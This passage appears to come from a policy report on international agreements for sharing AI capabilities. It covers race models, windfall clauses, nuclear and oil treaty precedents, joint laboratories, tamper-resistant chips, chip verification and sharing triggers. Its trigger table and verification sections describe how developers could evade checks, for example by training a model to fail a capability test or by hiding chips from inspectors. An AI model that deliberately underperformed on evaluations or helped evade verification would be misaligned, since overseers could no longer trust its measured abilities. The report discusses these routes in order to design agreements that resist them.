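- **Trust:** both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.

Whether sharing calms a race or makes it closer depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. A ratio of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. It also depends on the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0.7 if losing is worth 30% as much as winning. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give the following thresholds when states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. In the unequal case, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

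| Cost of catastrophe at which... | Winner's advantage 1 | Winner's advantage 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal states:** pausing together becomes stable | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| **Equal states:** racing stops being stable | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| **Unequal states:** the leader pauses even if the follower races | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| **Unequal states:** both pause | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Sharing the prize lowers every threshold, so governments would pause with less fear of catastrophe than they would otherwise need.

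The effect of sharing capability depends on where the states start. Suppose the winner takes everything and the harm from a catastrophe is 2. Unequal states are then in Subversion, where the follower races alone. Making them equal moves them to Trust, where both might pause if their diplomats can persuade each other. If the harm is 5, unequal states are already in Safe Harmony, where the leader is safe enough to pause and the follower is frightened enough to join it. Making them equal moves them to Trust, where a race becomes possible again.

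The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, and the states choose only once. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the role of capability sharing doesn't depend on whether one supports a ban. Equal capabilities might help if governments are only moderately afraid of AI, but could do harm if they are very afraid.

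### Choosing what to share

The models disagree about capability much more than about money or safety.

| Model | Sharing that helps | Sharing that can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | Older research, if the gap is moderate | A large share of the prize, if it leaves the leader with little to fear |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The prize; joint projects | Capability, unless enmity falls by more than the lead |
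| Stafford and colleagues | Capability, if the follower is hostile and already strong | Capability in other cases; sometimes safety methods |
| Bostrom | The prize; safety methods | Code and algorithms late in a race |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Information on capabilities while small leads matter little | The same information once small leads are decisive |
| Gan | Safety research that both sides carry out and verify | Compute |
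| Roussel and colleagues | The prize | Capability, if both states would otherwise pause |

Sharing the prize works well in most of the models because it makes taking risks less tempting and doesn't help anyone catch up, at least if the follower doesn't spend the money on chips.

How far sharing the prize can calm a race depends on how much governments value control. A promise of money will not restrain a government that mainly fears domination. An agreement may also be highly sensitive to how countries expect control to be split. In Gan's model, a mutual pause can last until month 18.9 if each country expects half of the strategic control. If the leader expects 60%, the follower gains less from cooperating and the limit falls to month 2.9.

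Danger encourages restraint, at least if governments believe it is real. In the first example, neither state would skip its safety tests if the loss from an accident were 12 points instead of 6, even with no agreement and the whole prize at stake. Sharing evidence about accidents might therefore encourage restraint more than sharing profits would. The evidence would have to convince both governments, since a state that is worried while its rival is not may end up pausing alone.

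The size of the gap is the hardest of these to use as a guide, because outsiders know the American lead only roughly and it keeps changing. A leader that doesn't know whether sharing research would calm its rival or tempt it could start with money, security fixes and safety methods, then add older research if the rival showed restraint. Compute should probably come last, because it speeds up everything the rival does next.

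## Whether a promise to share would be kept

A promise to share AI is hardest to keep when the other side most needs it. The leading state would lose little by sharing a model after a small advance, but after a large one it would be giving up much of what it had just gained. It might also have less reason then to fear the other state's anger.

The leader may be able to break the promise without doing so openly. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask what would stop a country from developing a better model in secret and sharing an inferior version. This could leave the follower worse off than receiving nothing. After testing the inferior model, a ministry may wrongly decide that its power grid is safe, when without a model it would have known that it was guessing.

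### Signing before anyone has won

Suppose a jump in AI is worth 100 points to the state that makes it and nothing to its rival. Without an agreement, each state also loses 10 points because they race and threaten each other. They consider a deal in which the winner gives the loser 30 points and neither side races.

If each state has an even chance of winning, the deal is worth an average of 50 points to each, compared with 40 without it, so both would sign. A state with an 80% chance would get an average of 62 points with the deal and 70 without it, so it would refuse. It would accept a deal that shared about 16 points.

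Suppose that the states had even chances, signed the 30-point deal, and one of them has won. The winner keeps 70 points if it shares as agreed, and 90 if it refuses and the old hostility returns. It would willingly hand over at most 10 points, the amount it would lose to that hostility. States can agree on a larger share by signing early, but they need something other than the winner's goodwill to secure the part above 10 points.

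The most detailed plan for a promise of this kind is the windfall clause for AI companies mentioned earlier. In the version that O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out in *The Windfall Clause*, it is a binding contract, and what a company owes depends on its profits as a share of the world economy:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output
- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output
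- 20% of profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% of anything above that

For example, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is projected to be worth $268 trillion, would owe $488 billion for that year. An earlier paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), estimated what this promise would cost a company signing in 2019. It assumed a 1% chance of reaching such profits, payments that then continued for ever, and a discount of about 10% a year for the delay. The expected cost was about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

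At the same discount rate, a company that had just reached those profits would face payments worth about $4.9 trillion, some 7,500 times as much. A company is therefore much less likely to sign once it has a clear prospect of a windfall, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive.

The same increase in cost gives the company a reason to avoid sharing its profits. It might move them to a subsidiary that had not signed, pay them to shareholders first, or sell its AI to another company. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the contract cover subsidiaries, and they note that money from a sale would also count as profit, but they expect other loopholes to remain. A state could try something similar, such as transferring its best model from a company covered by the agreement to a military laboratory that was not.

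A company that refused to pay could be sued, and American courts would judge its promise by what it cost when signed. The 2019 paper compares this to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. The options later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, and Facebook still had to honour them. If the United States or China refused to hand over a model, no court could force it to.

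There is some theoretical evidence that companies would not regret signing a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to a model of AI competition and found that companies rarely wanted to withdraw, even after learning each other's capabilities. Companies were also more willing to join when the competition was more dangerous. But a company that learns it is ahead can still lose, so this is a milder test than asking a company that has already won to pay.

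The clause's 1% bracket may be its most useful feature for states. A company would start making small payments long before it earned a windfall, which would show whether the system worked and make it harder to deny later that the promise was binding. States could likewise start by sharing notices and test results for ordinary models. If the leader failed to share these, the follower would be warned early and would have lost little.

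### What happened to Britain's nuclear agreement

During the Second World War, the United States made a promise much like the one proposed for AI. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Roosevelt and Churchill approved on 19 August, pooled British and American work on the atomic bomb. It provided for "full and effective interchange" of scientific research between people working on the same parts of the project. The two countries would share information about large plants only as far as was needed for the project to succeed quickly. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war.

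A year later, at Hyde Park in New York State, the two leaders agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat. It would last "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so on paper neither country could end it alone.

Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park text. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of it that a trusted officer had flown out.

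In November 1945, President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a new memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by a State Department official, Arneson, describes what followed. When Britain decided to build reactors to make plutonium, Prime Minister Attlee asked for information to help. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had said it included the design of plants. American officials also worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

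Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act, which prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data to give a foreign nation an advantage could go to prison for up to twenty years. The Act made exceptions only for treaties approved by the Senate and agreements that Congress approved later. The promises made at Quebec and Hyde Park had neither form of approval, so they were not exempt.

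Congress had not known about them. According to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Senator McMahon told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." Congress's ignorance explains only part of the failure. Truman signed the bill even though his officials had the British photograph and Attlee had warned, as Truman recalled in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, that it would stop the sharing of atomic secrets with Britain.

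In June 1947, Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained to the American ambassador, Douglas, of a feeling in London that the United States had not kept the two agreements. Douglas wrote in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* that he had replied that the law now forbade a full exchange.

The United States returned to negotiations because it needed uranium. Since July 1946 the United States and Britain had divided new ore equally, and Britain was accumulating far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, the United States received most of the ore and Britain received information in nine agreed areas. But the arrangement allowed exchanges only as far as each country's laws permitted, and Arneson notes that the Americans remained more restrictive than Britain wanted. Nuclear cooperation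 became close again only in 1958, after Britain had built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

Britain was an ally that had contributed to the work, so a rival would have even less reason to rely on such a promise. An AI agreement could avoid some of Britain's mistakes if the legislature approved it in public and the text specified exactly which model or document the leader must deliver. Neither step would prevent a later Congress from changing the law, and Britain's AI testers did lose access to American models for several weeks in 2026. The uranium case is more encouraging, because the United States cooperated once it needed uranium that Britain could withhold.

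### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

At Reykjavik in October 1986, President Reagan made a similar offer to a rival, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan wanted to continue the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles. Gorbachev worried that a country with such a defence could attack without fear of retaliation.

Reagan proposed a binding treaty under which the United States would share research that proved useful for defence. According to the American record of his meeting with Gorbachev on 12 October 1986, published by the National Security Archive, he argued that the technology would threaten no one if everyone had it, and that sharing it would be in America's own interest.

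Gorbachev did not believe the promise, and said at the summit that the Americans would not even share their oil-drilling technology. He wanted both countries to promise to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, for ten years, and to keep SDI research in the laboratory during that time. He said that if the countries were going to reduce their nuclear weapons, each had to be certain that the other could not act behind its back. Reagan refused the limits on SDI, and the summit ended without an agreement.

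Reagan may well have been sincere, but he had little more than two years left in office and a working shield was much further away, so a later president would have had to hand it over. Gorbachev's oil-drilling remark was a reasonable test of the promise, because a state that will not share a less sensitive technology today gives its rival little reason to expect a more sensitive one later.

Gorbachev preferred an immediate restriction over a gift that might arrive in a decade. A Chinese leader would probably respond the same way to an American offer to share a future model, especially while American export controls keep the best chips out of China. Relaxing some of those controls, or giving China ordinary security tools, would make the larger promise more believable.

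### Spreading the plants

In 1946, a group of American officials and experts tried to design a system of nuclear control that would be safe even if a country broke its word. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* started from the principle that nations should not do intrinsically dangerous nuclear work themselves. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium, the stockpiles and the plants that could make material for bombs.

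The authority would spread these plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a decisive share. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but everyone would see this as a sign that it was preparing for war. It would then need time to make bombs, and other countries could seize the plants on their own territory and make bombs too. Because a government might break its promise, the design is meant to make any breach public and its benefit temporary.

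It was weaker during the transition. The United States would reveal its knowledge in stages, starting with theory that might shorten a rival's work by a year or so, if at all. Its bombs and plants would stay in place at first, while the authority took control of uranium around the world. The report said the United States would still be in a favourable position if the system broke down halfway. The Soviet Union could read this as a reason to refuse, since it would open its mines to foreigners while its rival still had the bombs. It rejected the revised version that the United States presented to the United Nations, so nobody found out whether the system would work.

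States could spread AI data centres among themselves in the same way. If three countries each hosted a third of the best chips, a country that seized the chips it hosted would still have less computing power than the other two combined. It would also have fewer chips than it had expected to use under the agreement.

The comparison with nuclear plants fails for the models themselves. A country that seizes a nuclear plant must still make bombs, but one that seizes a data centre may have a finished model as soon as it gets past the security. An engineer could also copy the weights without anyone noticing, so other members would get no warning. Spreading out data centres creates more places from which the weights could be stolen. To protect the models as well as the chips, members would need to ensure that a model could not run outside the approved machines.

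### The oil agreement and its 7% threshold

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, oil importers set up a sharing system with a definite trigger. Under the 1974 treaty that founded the International Energy Agency, the system would take effect if the members' total supply fell, or was likely to fall, by at least 7%. Each member would then have to reduce consumption, and those with more oil than a formula allowed would make some available to the others. A separate rule covered a single member that lost more than 7% of its own supply.

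The treaty also provided that the measures would go ahead once the agency's staff found that supplies had fallen far enough, unless the members voted to stop them. This reversed the usual rule that members must vote before acting, so a reluctant government could not block help merely by delaying a vote.

Members never activated the allocation in the system's first fifty years. During the 1979 Iranian revolution, the group's shortage stayed below 7%, but panic buying helped to more than double the price of oil. Sweden asked for help under the rule for single countries, but members did not activate the system. From the 1991 Gulf War onwards, members preferred to release their emergency reserves together, which they could do without waiting for a 7% loss.

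It is therefore unknown whether governments would have sent oil to one another in a serious crisis. The system may have discouraged embargoes against individual members, but it has no record of forcing a country to give up something it badly wanted. The 1979 crisis revealed a problem with the trigger, which measured how much oil was missing, although most of the harm came from the price. An AI trigger based only on hacking tests could likewise miss a model that was dangerous because of its skill in biology or weapons design.

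Oil was also an easier case than AI, because governments could count barrels and no country would have permanently dominated the others by keeping a few extra tankers of oil.

### A laboratory that both rivals share

To address the risk that one country would share an inferior model, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory for the United States and China. It would combine leading companies from both countries, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and receive both governments' AI investment. The laboratory would train one model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a state that could run far fewer copies of the same model would gain much less from it.

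If the laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, both countries would already have the best model, so neither would have to trust the other's account of its own. This would also remove the follower's motive for a preventive attack, as long as the follower was sure that no better model existed elsewhere.

That condition is hard to guarantee. Each country would receive all the joint laboratory's methods, so a secret national project could start from the frontier and would need only one important improvement to overtake the laboratory. A better laboratory would give such a project a better starting point. Private companies could also overtake the laboratory, unless both governments kept enough chips and researchers away from them.

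If the arrangement collapsed, the two countries would be left with similar knowledge and computing power, so each would have less time to respond to a breach than it has today.

### Benefits that stop when cooperation stops

A simpler method is to deliver benefits in instalments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft for a pact led by the United States and China. It suggests access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as one reward for countries that join. A country that started a forbidden project could lose that access.

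Sharing in instalments gives the follower a reason to comply, but it does much less to hold the leader to its promise, because the leader controls the supply. To do that, the follower must have something the leader wants every month, as Britain had with uranium. China could offer rare minerals, inspections of its data centres or restraint in cyberattacks.

Suppose cooperating with the follower is worth 2 points a month to the leader, and the leader could gain 30 points by keeping a new model to itself. The leader does better to cooperate only if it expects the relationship to last more than 15 months. If it thought the new model would make the follower irrelevant within six months, it would lose only 12 points by breaking the agreement. The prospect of losing future cooperation therefore gives the leader the most reason to keep its promise when progress is steady, and the least after a very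 large jump.

### Chips that enforce the rules

If neither side trusts the other's future government, they could build part of the agreement into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra security processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could report what the chip was doing or block forbidden tasks. It would accept new rules only if all the member states, or a large majority of them, had cryptographically signed the change.

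A future president or party secretary could not then cancel the rules with an order. A state that could make its own chips might build new ones without the processor, but that would take time and give the others a chance to react.

Such chips could in principle block a new model from running until the developer had shared it, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without an escrow provider, a trusted third party that holds the model and releases it when the conditions are met. They think states would more likely enforce the duty to share by other means and use the chips to make sharing safer. The leader could send a model to secure chips in another country. The recipient could then use it in private but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the leader could not take the model back.

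This would solve several problems with ordinary access over a network. A ministry could test the model on a copy of its power grid without showing the grid to the developer, and it would not lose the model in a crisis. But the ministry would still see only how the model behaved with its safeguards on, unless the agreement gave testers a special version.

The chips could also give each side a veto. Each group of states might hold part of a digital licence that the others' chips need to keep working. If the leader broke its promise, a follower would then have a strong response, which is to switch off the leader's data centres. The follower could also use this power for blackmail, and the leader would have to accept that risk before knowing what the follower would demand.

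Much depends on whether anyone can tamper with the chips. One proposed safeguard is to examine one chip in every thousand closely. If a manufacturer slipped in 5,000 altered chips, inspectors would have a more than 99% chance of examining at least one. That chance falls to 63% for 1,000 altered chips and 0.1% for a single one. Training a large model in secret would take thousands of chips, but stealing a finished model might take only one. The hardware is therefore better suited to preventing a hidden training run than to keeping a shared model from leaking.

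Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state secretly finding a flaw that affects a very large number of chips. That state could escape the rules and then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw. Everyone else would still be bound by the rules, and the state would gain more than if the chips had never existed.

They also expect leaders and followers to want different promises. A leader would rather guarantee that its AI will not threaten other countries' nuclear deterrents, because this lets it keep its lead. A follower would rather have a guarantee that the balance of power will not change, and it has the best chance of getting one early, while its existing military and economic strength still counts.

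### Looking for a better model elsewhere

None of these arrangements can reassure a follower that suspects the leader of hiding its best work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A developer can spread a training run over many small sites, but only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting chips in person and installing cameras. Chips would need better protection against tampering before they could reliably report their own location.

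Each data centre would keep a record of what its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared work on machines both sides trusted. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large secret training run.

The 2025 draft pact would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, while 5,000 hidden H100s would need less than a week.

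Inspectors would have to find such runs even if a sharing agreement allowed them. Suppose they accounted for 98% of a country's million chips. The remaining 20,000 could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, about 15 times Scher and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. This is probably far too little to train one of the best models of 2026 from scratch, but it might well be enough to improve a model the country already had. Inspectors who had ruled out a larger secret project could therefore still miss an improved secret model.

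Inspectors can more easily check that the developer has not switched models. Scher and Thiergart describe running the test inside a secure part of the chip, which confirms that the code and weights match those of the model the developer trained or uses. The follower then knows it tested a real model, though the leader may have another.

Most of these methods still needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. Interviews and whistleblower protection need much less, and an employee is more likely than a camera to reveal that the company's best model was missing from the list. These programmes would probably work better in countries where employees can speak without fear of prison.

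### What should trigger the duty to share

Even a leader that intended to keep its promise could argue that the time had not yet come. The agreement therefore needs a trigger that both sides can recognise. Three measures are plausible candidates:

| Trigger | Earliest time it could apply | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | When the training run begins | Divide the run into parts, or improve an existing model |
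| Test score | During training or soon after it | Stop just below the score, or train the model to fail the test |
| Speed of AI research | After weeks or months of measurement | Withhold internal data |

Compute gives the earliest notice, but it measures the effort put into a model and is a weak guide to what the model can do. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with a given amount of compute rapidly become more capable as methods improve. If the compute needed for a certain ability fell by two-thirds every year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would be about nine times too high after two years. Negotiators would have to lower the threshold regularly, and the leader could block the change. Negotiators could write a schedule of reductions into the original agreement, but this would cause more false alarms if progress slowed.

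Test scores measure the danger more directly, but a small test is unreliable. Suppose the trigger is a score of at least 50% on 20 hacking exercises. A model that would normally pass 40% of such exercises has about a 24% chance of setting off the trigger by luck, while a model that would normally pass 60% has a 13% chance of failing to set it off. With 100 exercises, both chances fall to 3% or less. The testers would have to keep the exercises secret and replace them often, or developers could train for them.

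A single threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. O'Keefe and colleagues deal with the same problem by making a company's total payment rise smoothly with its profits. An AI agreement could similarly require notice at one score, supervised testing at a higher one and help with defences at a third.

A speed-up in AI research would be the most valuable warning, since it could show that a much larger jump was coming. It is also the hardest to measure. METR needed 11 weeks to estimate Anthropic's speed-up, and its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. If a doubling of research speed triggered sharing, each government could choose the method that gave the result it wanted.

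The measurement would also take too long. In the earlier example with the larger jump, the rival could use its model from day 120, and the ministry needed 75 days to test, decide and act. If assessors started on day 0 and took 11 weeks to confirm the trigger, the ministry would finish on day 152, 32 days late. A test that confirmed the trigger in 14 days would let the ministry finish on day 89, 31 days early.

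The first threshold should be low, perhaps a training run of a certain size or an unusually high early test score, because a missed alarm could use up all the time the follower has for assessment. A false alarm would do the leader very little harm if the first duty were only to send a dated notice. As in the oil treaty, the duty could take effect when independent staff found that a developer had crossed the threshold, unless the members voted to stop it. The leader should not have enough votes to stop it alone.
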